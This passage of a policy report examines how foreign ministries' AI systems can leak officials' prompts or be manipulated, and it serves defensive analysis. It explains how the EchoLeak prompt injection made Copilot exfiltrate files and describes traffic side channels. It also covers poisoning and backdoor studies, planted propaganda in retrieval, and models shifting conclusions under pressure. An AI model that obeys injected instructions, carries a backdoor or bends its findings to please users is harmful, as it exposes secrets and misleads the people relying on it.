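The earlier calculation changes if the attacker removes a cable instead of adding a recommendation. Suppose again that 300 of the 1,000 altered briefs reach the minister. There is no added recommendation for her to believe, so that step drops out. By Jervis's argument, she might have ignored the cable anyway, so assume that it would have changed her decision in only 2 cases out of 10. If somebody who remembers the cable mentions it half of the time, 30 decisions change instead of 12. Removing the cable changes more decisions than adding a recommendation unless the cable would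 have changed her decision in fewer than 8 cases out of 100. These guesses are as rough as before, but they suggest that a ministry should worry at least as much about what its system leaves out as about what it recommends.

### What untampered models advise

A ministry needs to know what a model advised before in order to notice that somebody has altered its advice. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds et al., 2025), a project of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) and the company Scale AI, measured what seven models advise. Experts wrote 400 scenarios about escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances, and the researchers produced 66,473 questions from them by swapping the countries' names. In one scenario, a state has declared a border treaty void and thinks its forces can match its neighbour's. The model must advise that state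 either to accept the border or to send troops into the disputed area. The two states may be China and Russia, Germany and France, or the United States and Mexico.

The models differed most on escalation, the only one of the four subjects where the differences were statistically significant. Qwen2 72B and Llama 3.1 8B recommended force most often, while GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were among the most restrained. Even within Llama 3.1, the small version chose force at a rate 26 percent higher than the large one when given three options.

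The models' advice also depended on which country was asking. Three models advised the United States and Britain to use force in more than half of the two-option scenarios, but no model did so for China, India or Russia. CSIS's *Asking AI How to Respond to a Foreign Policy Decision* reports that in a later version of the test, all eight models gave the United States, Britain and France more escalatory advice than China and Russia. Jensen and colleagues suspect the training data may be responsible.

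These scenarios have no agreed right answers, so the benchmark can show that models differ but not which gives better advice. The researchers tested seven models, only in English, and newer models have replaced them all. The models also had to choose from a short list of actions, whereas diplomats more often ask for a summary.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested newer models in a longer and more extreme setting. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

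At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. No model chose any of the eight options involving a concession, even when losing. GPT-5.2's behavior changed most with the circumstances. It crossed the tactical nuclear threshold in 17 percent of games without a deadline and in every game with one. Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the rest of the scenario, but the change is large enough to show that a model can seem restrained in one test and not in another.

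The 95 percent figure comes from models playing leaders who could win or lose, and some of the instructions told them that their opportunity might not come again, so it does not measure the chance that a ministry's chatbot would recommend a nuclear strike. Payne notes that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions. The complete absence of concessions is more relevant to diplomacy, where negotiators make them routinely. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), which also found little de-escalation except by GPT-4, suggests that models may have learned from a scholarly literature that covers how conflicts escalate more than how they calm down, though this remains a hypothesis.

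### Changing the supplier, or having the model changed

A government that changes its supplier may therefore change the advice its officials receive, even if nobody attacks the system or intends the advice to change. StateChat moved from Anthropic's Claude to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in 2026. Earlier models from both companies were among the less escalatory in the CSIS benchmark, so this change may have made little difference to advice about the use of force. But the benchmark did not cover GPT-4.1, and it does not measure which cables a model puts first in a summary.

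A ministry that chooses the model with the best test scores could get one that is more inclined to find what its officials hope to find. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) gave fourteen leading models data with a known right answer, then pressed them towards a particular conclusion. The models most likely to be right without pressure were often the most likely to shift towards that conclusion when pressed.

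CSIS's *AI Biases in Critical Foreign Policy Decisions* recommends that governments test and audit models routinely, including before deployment. Such tests work best while the model is supposed to stay the same. A ministry can ask it the same questions every month and investigate if the answers start to lean a new way. After a change of supplier, many answers will differ for innocent reasons, so officials may mistake a planted bias for a quirk of the new model.

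Small shifts are also hard to detect. Suppose a model recommended escalation in 30 percent of scenarios before an update and 35 percent afterwards. With 100 scenarios each time, which is the size of the benchmark's escalation set, the standard error of the difference is about 6.6 percentage points if the two sets of answers are independent:

√[(0.30 × 0.70 + 0.35 × 0.65) / 100] ≈ 0.066

A 5-point shift would be hard to distinguish from random variation. The ministry would need about 700 scenarios each time for the shift to equal two standard errors, though it could use fewer if it gave both versions the same scenarios and compared their answers one by one. Even then, it would detect bias only on subjects the scenarios covered.

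### The strike on Minab

The most serious recent allegation of over-reliance on AI concerns a strike on 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, when two Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in Minab. A UN mission reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), which also cites a Bloomberg report that Maven, the US military's AI targeting system, had recommended the site. Bloomberg also reported that officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review blamed outdated intelligence and satellite imagery, staffing cuts and over-reliance on AI, according to Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026), an article in a partisan newsletter.

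Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The retired US general David Petraeus believes that a human made the final decision. He may well be right, but that person may still not have checked the recommendation. The Pentagon has not published its review, and AI's role remains in dispute.

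None of these accounts alleges tampering. If Bloomberg's is correct, old data led to the kind of result an attacker might seek with false data, and too few people were in a position to notice. Kahn and colleagues distinguish automation bias in an individual from an organisation's decision to rely on a system more than its accuracy justifies. Staffing cuts are an example of the second, and training individual users would not make up for them. A foreign ministry could make the same mistake less visibly if its chatbot saved time and it then employed fewer desk officers, who are the people most likely to remember a cable that the summary left out.

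## How can an attacker learn what officials ask and what the system knows?

An attacker can steal an analytical system's stored prompts and documents, compromise the supplier that runs it, or intercept traffic between the ministry and the supplier. The attacker can also manipulate the model into outputting files, or copy the model and query the copy.

### Why prompts can reveal more than documents

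Officials often ask a chatbot about an option before anyone has put it in a document, and a log of prompts includes the options they later dropped. People also often describe their whole situation to a chatbot instead of typing a few keywords as they would into a search engine, according to *Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), a study of what chatbot websites leak.

Suppose a trade delegation publicly demands that the other side immediately abolish its 20 percent tariff on farmed salmon. Privately, the delegation's ministers would accept a cut spread over five years. During one week, its members type five requests into their chatbot.

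| Day | Request | What it suggests on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | List trade agreements that removed a fish tariff in stages | Background reading |
| Tuesday | Estimate our salmon exports if a 20 percent tariff fell by 4 points a year | Routine modelling |
| Wednesday | Which salmon processors depend most on this market? | Concern about a few firms |
| Thursday | How did fish farmers' associations react to earlier gradual cuts? | Preparation for a meeting |
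| Friday | Explain to fish farmers, in plain language, how a staged tariff cut works | Public information work |

None of the requests is secret, and the chatbot could answer all five from public sources. Together, they suggest that the delegation is preparing to accept a staged cut, probably over five years, and has begun to think about how to explain it at home.

A rough calculation shows how such weak clues add up. Suppose the other side first puts the chance that the delegation would accept a staged cut at 20 percent, or odds of 1 to 4. Suppose also that each request is twice as likely to come from a delegation that would accept one as from a delegation that would not. Five requests then multiply the odds by 2⁵, or 32:

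1/4 × 32 = 8

Odds of 8 to 1 are a probability of about 89 percent. This figure treats the five requests as independent clues, an assumption that favors the eavesdropper. One officer's memo may have prompted all five, and a delegation that had firmly rejected staged cuts would still study them to argue against them. If the five requests gave only as much evidence as two independent clues, the probability would be 50 percent. The names and times in the log would also help the eavesdropper, because he could see whether the chief negotiator or an intern was asking.

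If the system searches the web, an outsider may learn some of officials' questions without breaking into anything. *MosaicLeaks* (2026) examines this risk for research agents, AI programs that alternate between searching private files and the web. A second model, standing in for an observer, sees only the web searches, in order, and tries to infer the private questions behind them. In one example, the agent first searches for a health company's patient satisfaction rate and then for a benchmark for "87% patient satisfaction". The second search reveals the figure the agent found between the two searches, possibly in a private file. A ministry could strip names and figures from outgoing searches, but the results would be less useful.

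### Stored prompts, document stores and insiders

The people who can read a log include the system's administrators, any contractors who analyse how staff use the system, and anyone who steals their passwords. A ministry can encrypt the log, separate it by office and record who opens it. It can also delete old entries, but investigators may need them after an incident.

Retrieval should skip any document the officer has no right to read, but it makes old mistakes in access permissions more serious. If somebody left a folder of negotiating instructions open to the whole ministry years ago, few colleagues would have found it by browsing, but a search by meaning could show it to anyone who asks about the subject. The ministry therefore has to correct its permissions before it connects the document store to a model.

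An outsider can get the same view by taking over an officer's account. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a hacking operation that targeted diplomatic and government staff and that the company links to Russian state espionage. The hackers tricked users into giving them access tokens for Microsoft 365, Microsoft's online office software, and took mail from at least eight organisations. A token lets a device stay signed in without asking for the password again. Anthropic does not report that the hackers used the tokens to question an AI assistant, but where an assistant accepts the same sign-in, an intruder could ask it for the most interesting files.

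An insider already has an account on the system. In the past, an official who wanted to sell secrets had to know where they were and carry away copies, but now he could ask for a summary and photograph the screen. A ministry that logs questions can notice when somebody on the fisheries desk starts asking about missile sales. A dishonest administrator is harder to catch because he may be able to edit the log, but a second team can keep a copy that he cannot change.

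### The supplier's computers and public chatbots

Encryption protects a prompt on its way to the supplier, but the supplier's computers normally have to decrypt it before the model can process it. The supplier's engineers, an intruder in its cloud, or a government with the legal power to demand the prompt might then read it.

The clearest public example exposed Chinese and Russian users. According to Anthropic, the Chinese company Moonshot AI secretly forwarded almost 300,000 requests to Anthropic's model Claude over ten days from customers who thought they were using Moonshot's own model. One customer, whom Anthropic considers likely to be affiliated with the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance records of one person and asked whether that person was behaving abnormally. The records came from hundreds of cameras in the city of Chengdu, some of them outside military facilities. DeepSeek,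 another Chinese developer, forwarded requests from a technician working with data from an agency tied to Russia's defence ministry. These requests contained working login details for a Russian government database.

This account comes from Anthropic, which competes with both companies and accuses them of copying its model. If it is right, an American company learned, without trying to spy on anyone, whom a probable Chinese military user was watching. The users could not tell which company was reading their prompts. Anthropic also reports that some resellers of access to AI models save and sell their customers' conversations.

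A ministry can avoid resellers, sign a contract that limits what the supplier may keep, and check that the supplier complies. It can also run the model on its own machines so that the supplier sees no prompts, but then it has to guard those machines itself.

None of this helps if officials paste documents into a public chatbot. In the summer of 2025, the acting director of CISA, Madhu Gottumukkala, uploaded contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT, Politico reported in January 2026. CISA is the agency that defends US civilian government networks. The documents were not classified, but they were marked for official use, according to IBTimes UK's *Cyber Chief Madhu Gottumukkala Caught in ChatGPT Scandal*. CISA's parent department, the Department of Homeland Security, blocked ChatGPT for its employees at the time, but Gottumukkala had obtained special permission to use it.

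Four officials said the uploads set off internal security alerts and led to a departmental review, according to TechRepublic's *Trump's Acting Cyber Chief Allegedly Leaked Data to ChatGPT*. CISA described the acting chief's access as "short-term and limited". In a letter, Senator Grassley (2026) asked him for a list of the documents and asked whether anyone had contacted OpenAI about removing them. None of these accounts suggests that a foreign state obtained the files. The case shows that monitoring can detect an upload without preventing it, and that a senior official may get an exemption from a rule that binds everyone else.

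A public chatbot can also expose conversations to companies other than its developer. *Penny for Your Prompts* cites an earlier study that found some chatbot websites shared information about users' conversations with outside tracking companies. Many sites title each conversation with a summary of the user's request, so the title alone can reveal what an official is working on. Blocking public chatbots on office computers reduces this risk, but staff can still use their phones, as some American diplomats reportedly do. Giving staff an approved tool that does the job well would probably protect conversations better than blocking.

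### What encrypted traffic gives away

An eavesdropper who cannot decrypt a chatbot's reply can still see how large each piece of it is and when it arrives. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and most services send each token or small group of tokens to the user immediately. Encryption hides the text but leaves its length almost unchanged, so a long word produces a larger piece of data than a short one. Answers on the same subject tend to have similar patterns of sizes and pauses.

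In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether these patterns reveal the topic of a conversation. The two Microsoft researchers used a language model to write 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, and sent each version 100 times to the model they were testing. They mixed these with 11,716 unrelated questions from the website Quora and recorded the encrypted traffic. They trained programs to recognise the money-laundering conversations and tested them on unseen versions of the question. They repeated this for 28 commercial models.

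The main score combines the share of target conversations a program finds with the share of its alarms that are correct, and 100 percent is perfect. The best program scored above 97 percent for 17 of the 28 models. Scores also depended on which company ran the model. The score for GPT-4.1 mini, a smaller relative of the model behind StateChat, was 98.0 percent when OpenAI hosted it and 89.7 percent when Microsoft did. Scores for Google's models were between 82 and 84 percent, perhaps because Google sends many tokens at once.

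Eavesdroppers usually look for rare conversations, so false alarms can outnumber real finds even when the false alarm rate is low. McDonald and Bar Or projected their results to a case with 10,000 unrelated conversations for every one about money laundering. They projected that, for 17 models, the program would find a fifth of the target conversations with no false alarms.

The test was too small to establish this. If a program finds a share R of the target conversations and wrongly flags a share F of the others, the share of its alarms that are correct is:

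R / (R + 10,000 × F)

The published figures imply that each test contained about 2,340 unrelated questions. A program that raises no false alarms in 2,340 tries could have an actual false-alarm rate of about 1 in 780, at 95 percent confidence. At that rate, 10,000 unrelated conversations would produce about 13 false alarms, and fewer than 2 percent of all alarms would be correct. The researchers advise reading these projections conservatively.

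Watching one delegation is much easier than watching a whole country. If one in 50 of the delegation's conversations is about the chosen topic, there are 49 unrelated conversations for each target instead of 10,000, and about three in four alarms would be correct even at the pessimistic rate. But the delegation's other questions would be about related subjects, such as shrimp tariffs, which are probably harder to tell apart from the chosen topic than rainbows are from money laundering.

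The eavesdropper must be able to observe the network traffic. Microsoft's own summary, *Whisper Leak* (2025), gives the examples of a state working through an internet provider and someone on the same Wi-Fi network. An embassy normally connects through providers in the host country, and delegations stay in hotels. The Russian-linked hackers in Anthropic's report broke into at least three companies that run hotel guest Wi-Fi, but they used the access to infect guests' devices, not to analyse traffic.

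Even from a good position, an eavesdropper using this method can learn only that somebody is probably asking about a topic the eavesdropper chose in advance. The method would not have revealed the five-year transition in the salmon talks, but detecting a sudden run of questions about sanctions might provide a useful warning. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) lists other drawbacks, including that the eavesdropper must train a separate program for each provider and cannot tell which user is asking. A virtual private network, which puts many users' traffic into one encrypted stream, should make eavesdropping even harder.

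Related methods can recover more than the topic. *Detecting Shadow AI* cites earlier work in which researchers reconstructed 27 percent of an assistant's responses from the lengths of their tokens. Schneier's *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs* reproduces the summary of a study in which researchers exploited a technique for speeding up models. They extracted the contents of a confidential data store from experimental systems at more than 25 tokens a second.

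Suppliers responded to Whisper Leak before it became public. OpenAI began adding random text of varying length to each piece of a reply, and Microsoft did the same on its Azure cloud. Mistral made a similar change, and xAI introduced protections. In a test on Azure, the padding lowered the attack's score for one model from 97.5 to 92.9 percent. Microsoft considers the remaining risk no longer practical, but its researchers found that padding, grouping tokens and sending dummy data each gave only partial protection. A ministry can also have the whole answer sent at once, if its officials will accept the wait.

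### Prompt injection and EchoLeak

Prompt injection works because the model receives the officer's question and the retrieved documents as one text. If a document contains a sentence phrased as an instruction, the model may follow it. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* that language models have no built-in distinction between data and instructions. Developers can mark which text is data or train a model to favour its user's instructions, but these measures only make an attack less likely to succeed.

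In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found they could use this weakness to extract files through Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's mail and documents. They called the attack EchoLeak. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how it worked. The attacker sent an email that looked like normal business correspondence. The email had no effect until the recipient asked Copilot a question and the retrieval software fetched the email along with internal material. Copilot then followed instructions in the email, picked out sensitive details from the other material and placed them in a web address in its answer. The recipient's software contacted that address automatically, sending the details to the attacker.

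The recipient did not have to click on anything, and the attacker needed no account. The attacker could obtain whatever Copilot could read on the recipient's behalf, so an email to an ambassador would have been more useful to the attacker than one to a trainee. The attack also got past a filter Microsoft had built to catch hidden instructions.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its servers in May 2025 and disclosed it on 11 June. It knew of no victims among its customers. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US government's vulnerability database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Researchers found a related flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research tool that arose when a user connected it to a Gmail account. The data left from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's own network monitoring might have recorded nothing.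 OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025.

These were demonstrations by researchers, and they don't show that a foreign ministry has lost files this way. They are still relevant to ministries because Copilot is the only generative AI tool the British Foreign Office has cleared for its staff, and a foreign ministry's job includes receiving messages from foreign governments. A ministry could bar its assistant from reading outside mail, but the assistant then couldn't summarise a note from another country's embassy.

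Reddy and Gujral recommend keeping outside text separate from internal files, giving the assistant access to as little as possible and restricting which outside addresses its answers can reach. The last is probably the most dependable, because it works even when the model has been fooled. An NCSC official said that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection (ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks*). He advised reducing the harm it can do and considering whether to use a language model at all in a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk (Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*).

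### Copying the model

A thief who steals the weights gets the model itself. At two bytes per weight, a model with 100 billion weights takes up 200 gigabytes, which is large but manageable for a thief. The Russian-linked hackers in Anthropic's report extracted hundreds of gigabytes of other data. The likely thieves are state hackers and employees of the developer or its cloud host. Developers can limit how many people and machines handle the weights. Sharing weights with outsiders is risky even without a break-in. In 2023, the weights of Meta's LLaMA model appeared on a public file-sharing network a few days after Meta began giving them to approved researchers.

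Stolen weights don't include the ministry's document store, so their main value to a spy is the ability to query the model without anyone else seeing the questions. A foreign state that rents the same model from the supplier leaves a record of what it asks.

Distillation copies a model's abilities without access to its weights. The copier sends the model a very large number of questions, saves the answers and trains another model to give similar ones. Developers do this legitimately with their own models. In their September advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse Chinese companies of doing it to American models without permission, naming DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026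 to Alibaba, which it says used over 3,500 fraudulent accounts at the peak.

The advisory describes the campaigns as "likely with Chinese government awareness". SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that the advisory offers no direct evidence that the state ordered them. A Chinese embassy spokesman called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Some of the advisory's details are also doubtful. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025, but both came out after that period.

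A rival learns nothing about a particular ministry by distilling a commercial model. To copy how StateChat answers questions about American policy, the rival would need an account inside the department and would have to ask StateChat thousands of questions, which would stand out in the log. The copy would also be imperfect. A White House memo quoted by Defense One (2026) states that models made by unauthorised distillation do not match the full performance of the original.

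The agencies' proposed defence against distillation could affect governments more directly than distillation does. The agencies advise suppliers to subtly alter the answers they give suspected distillers and, SecureWorld reports, not to tell the account holder. SecureWorld also notes that a supplier may mistake a legitimate heavy user for a distiller. A supplier could make this mistake with a ministry that processes thousands of documents overnight, and the ministry's officials would then receive worse answers without knowing why.

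If a government ministry uses a model whose developer has published the weights, a rival can download the same model instead of stealing or distilling it. But the ministry can also run the model on its own machines and keep its prompts from any supplier. This may be a good trade-off for a ministry that mainly wants to keep its questions secret.

### Predicting officials without their documents

A rival with the same model but not the ministry's files could learn the model's general tendencies, such as how it summarises a border incident or whether it usually recommends compromise in fishing disputes. The rival could also test how the model summarises a diplomatic note before sending it. It would first need to know which model the ministry uses. The press has reported this for StateChat, and in other cases traffic analysis might help. *Detecting Shadow AI* cites a benchmark that identified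 models from encrypted traffic with 97.7 percent accuracy, averaged so that each model counted equally.

Predicting a particular decision is much harder. Suppose a minister must either hold firm or settle, and her decision agrees with the ministry's brief 70 percent of the time. A rival runs the same model on public documents, and its brief matches the real one 60 percent of the time. The rival predicts her decision correctly if both agreements hold or both fail:

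0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54

That is barely better than tossing a coin. If the rival also stole the private documents and matched the real brief 95 percent of the time, it would predict the minister's decision in 68 percent of cases. A more accurate copy would hardly help, because she ignores the brief 30 percent of the time.

These percentages are invented, and no published study appears to have measured how well a copied model predicts a government's decisions. The calculation also assumes that the rival knows what question the officer will ask, and a different question could produce a different brief. An analyst who has followed the minister's career might well do better than 54 percent without any model. The copy would be more useful against an office that sends out the model's answers with little change, such as one handling routine visa or licensing requests, because the second agreement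 would then be close to 100 percent.

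## How can an attacker change what the system concludes?

An attacker can change an analytical system's conclusions by altering the model, usually through its training data, or by planting false material where the system will find it when it answers a question. Altering the model takes longer but is harder to detect. Planting false material is much easier, and Russian propagandists already publish such material on a large scale. Hidden instructions like EchoLeak's can also change an answer, but a planted claim needs none if the model repeats it.

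### Sabotage and subversion

A sabotaged model might translate badly or lose track of long documents. Banerjee and Aarne expect developers to notice this fairly easily, because developers measure a model's performance throughout training. Some people already try to sabotage models for fun or in protest. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reports that a Reddit group devoted to poisoning AI models has gained 46,000 followers since January, and that similar groups once got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to say that Donald Trump had died of rabies.

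An attacker who wants a model to serve his interests could give it, in order of difficulty, a general bias, a backdoor (hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present) or what Banerjee and Aarne call a secret loyalty.

A general bias skews a model's answers in the same direction for every user. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, showed that training data can cause such a bias. They took Llama 2 13B, an open model trained on little Chinese text, and trained it further on news articles that the Chinese government had scripted. After 6,400 articles, the model answered questions in Chinese about China's leaders and institutions more favourably than the original in almost 80 percent of comparisons. Other Chinese text had a similar but weaker effect. The original model answered that China is an autocracy, while the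 retrained one answered that it is not and referred to "people's democracy".

A bias of this kind can arise without an attack. In a widely used set of Chinese training text, Waight and colleagues found 3.1 million documents that matched state-coordinated media, about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Commercial models also appear to have absorbed such text. Nine people compared the models' answers about China without knowing the language of the questions, and they rated the answer to the question asked in Chinese as more favourable in 75 percent of cases. The researchers believe this influence has so far been indirect and unintentional, but they warn that states could begin to use it deliberately.

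A model with a backdoor would write normal briefs until its input contained the trigger, such as the name of one disputed fishing ground, and would then understate the rival's catch. Backdoors already exist outside the laboratory. Banerjee and Aarne describe how a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, working alone and without access to the Chinese developer DeepSeek, put text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. Users could then get past the model's safety rules.

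A model with a secret loyalty would pursue another party's interests without any trigger. It would have to work out which briefs mattered to the attacker and when it could slant them unnoticed. Banerjee and Aarne present this as a forecast, judging that the models of the time lacked the intelligence, independence and awareness of their own situation to do it, but might gain them soon. They also doubt that an outsider who can only plant public data could shape a model so precisely. Models have improved since then, so their assessment of models' abilities may already be out of date, but no government has publicly reported finding a secret loyalty in a model it uses.

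### Poisoning the training data

Developers first train a model on an enormous amount of text, much of it from the public web, so anyone who publishes online can try to get text into the training data. In post-training, developers use a smaller and mostly private set of examples to turn the model into a useful assistant, and an attacker would normally need an insider to tamper with those. An outsider who publishes text online can't know whether the developer will collect it, whether it will survive filtering, or whether the model will learn what he intended.

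*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an attacker could poison a model with a fixed number of documents. Researchers had assumed that the attacker must control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1 percent, which would make larger models harder to poison because they train on more text.

The researchers trained models of four sizes from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (also called weights). Each model received about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the larger ones saw far more clean text. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text and ran every combination three times, which produced 72 models.

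Each poisoned document started with the opening of an ordinary text, continued with a trigger phrase and ended with several hundred random tokens. A model that had learned the pattern would write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish. The researchers gave each model 300 test prompts, with and without the trigger, and measured how much less predictable the trigger made its output.

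With 100 poisoned documents the attack failed. With 250 it worked at every size, although the largest models had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, a tiny share of the 260 billion on which the 13-billion-parameter models trained:

420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016 percent

This result does not show that an attacker could slant diplomatic briefs with 250 documents. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and every poisoned document trained the model to do the same thing. To favour one side in a fishing dispute, a model would have to identify what helps that side in many different situations and still write plausibly. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more documents. Their models were small by current standards and had not been through post-training, which might remove a backdoor.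 In a related test, they trained a model to switch from English to German at a trigger, and further training on clean text gradually weakened this response.

An earlier experiment comes closer to slanting diplomatic analysis. Researchers used as few as 100 poisoned examples to make an older model treat words of their choice as negative. An attacker might do the same with a foreign minister's name. But those examples were used in the later stage of training, which outsiders usually can't access.

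A ministry that fine-tunes a model on its own briefs has reason to guard them closely. When Souly and colleagues poisoned fine-tuning data, the number of bad examples mattered much more than their share of the data. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success, so a ministry could not expect to counteract a few false briefs by adding thousands of sound ones.

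Developers filter their data, but a filter would have to be extremely accurate to stop an attack that needs so few documents. If it removes 99.9 percent of poisoned documents, an attacker who needs 250 to get through must publish 250,000:

250 / (1 − 0.999) = 250,000

Banerjee and Aarne make a similar calculation for a model with 5 trillion parameters and find that the attacker would still need to supply only about 0.0003 percent of its training text. A state could publish that much. But the calculation assumes that the filter judges each document separately, and 250,000 documents that repeat an unusual phrase would be easier to spot if the filter compared them.

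### Seeding the web that models search

Poisoned training data cannot affect a model that has finished training. An attacker who wants faster results can target retrieval instead, because a model that searches the web may repeat a claim within days of its publication.

The best-known attempt is the Pravda network, a group of websites that appear independent but republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators in many languages. The French government agency VIGINUM exposed it in February 2024 (*TildeOpen LLM*, 2026). Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), who work for NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, report in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* that the network published 3.6 million articles that year. They argue that its real audience is AI models.

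Sadeghi and Blachez tested ten chatbots on false claims from the Russian propaganda network Pravda and reported that the chatbots repeated the claims 33 percent of the time. The chatbots refuted the claims in 48 percent of cases and gave no useful answer in 18 percent, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russian propaganda network Pravda tricks 33% of AI responses in 49 countries* (2025). The researchers asked the chatbots, for example, why Ukraine's president had banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network. He had not banned it, and it had never been available in Ukraine.

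A few weeks later, an audit in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* found much lower rates. For *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) asked four chatbots 13 questions, repeatedly and from two countries, and collected 416 answers. Only 5 percent supported a false claim, and 8 percent cited a Pravda site, often with a warning. All 34 answers that cited the network were to narrowly worded questions. None of the 96 answers about well-known, widely debunked claims cited it.

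Alyukov and colleagues conclude that the main cause is gaps in coverage, which they call data voids. When reliable outlets have published nothing on a subject, a chatbot uses whatever it finds. They also criticise NewsGuard for withholding its full list of questions and for mixing answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation. They acknowledge that their own evidence is also limited. They asked the same 13 questions 32 times each, which shows how consistent the chatbots are, but a different 13 questions might have produced a very different rate.

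Larger audits followed in 2026. For *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs* (2026), Greene and Shapiro built software that writes questions from both Kremlin propaganda and ordinary news about Ukraine. Their article *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (2026) reports that they put 6,000 questions to five models and collected nearly 90,000 answers. Fewer than 10 percent of answers to the propaganda-based questions agreed with the propaganda, and the rate was even lower for questions based on ordinary news.

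Two other 2026 studies found higher rates. The British think tank Demos analysed 3,000 answers from five models about claims made by a Russian organisation under EU sanctions. About one in six answers supported the claims, 31 percent used them without mentioning their origin, and 52 percent rebutted them, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження: ШІ відтворює російські фейки* (2026). The Global Disinformation Index asked only about data voids. In its *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 repeated false or contested claims in 70 percent of answers and Mistral Large in 71 percent.

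GDI counted an answer as repeating a claim even if the model named the source and added a warning. Of the answers that repeated a claim, Claude presented it as true in 28 percent and Mistral in 48 percent. As a share of all the answers, that is:

Claude: 0.70 × 0.28 ≈ 20 percent
Mistral: 0.71 × 0.48 ≈ 34 percent

One question was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. According to GDI, it had not. Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and said it had found no independent confirmation. Mistral's eight answers ranged from finding no evidence of the capture to stating it as fact.

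Most of the difference between these audits probably comes from the choice of questions. Even NewsGuard's co-chief executive, Crovitz, now blames missing coverage in *‘Data Voids’ Cause AI Models to Spread Russian Disinformation*. It is less clear whether anyone exploits the gaps on purpose. Alyukov and colleagues think the Pravda network copies pro-Kremlin material in bulk without looking for gaps. But an attacker can easily create one by reporting an event that never happened, since no reliable outlet will have covered it. Paywalls make this easier. *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, points out that leading newspapers often charge readers or block AI companies' software, while state media are free.

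The low average rates are less reassuring for an embassy than for the general public, because embassy staff ask more often about places and people that the international press ignores. Language may add to the problem. NewsGuard's *Reports* records that leading chatbots spread false pro-China claims 33 percent of the time in Mandarin and 24 percent in English. No published audit has tested a foreign ministry's own system, so it is unknown how often planted claims reach diplomats this way.

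### A planted claim in an embassy's daily summary

Suppose an embassy's analytical system searches the local web every night and summarizes the news for the morning. A rival state wants the fisheries talks to fail. It invents a story that the host country's fisheries minister promised, at a closed meeting in a small port, to shut the northern fishing grounds to foreign boats whatever the talks decide. It publishes the story in the regional language on a website that looks like the port's local newspaper, and puts reworded versions on two other sites.

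| Stage | What happens | What could catch the claim | Why the check might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | Three unknown sites carry the story | The embassy keeps a list of established local outlets | The list is old, and real local sites open and close often |
| Search | The software finds these three articles and no others | The software flags stories that appear only on new sites | The attacker set up the sites a year ago and filled them with real news |
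| Summary | The model merges the articles into one item beginning "local media report" | Each item must name its sources and link to them | The model treats three copies as three independent reports |
| Reading | The press officer reads the summary | A local colleague telephones somebody in the port | She has twenty items to read and ten minutes |
| Cable | The fisheries officer mentions the promise in a cable | A senior colleague asks where the story came from | The officer cites the embassy's own summary |
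| Capital | The desk officer reads the cable before the talks | No other source has heard of the promise | The meeting was supposedly closed, so silence proves little |

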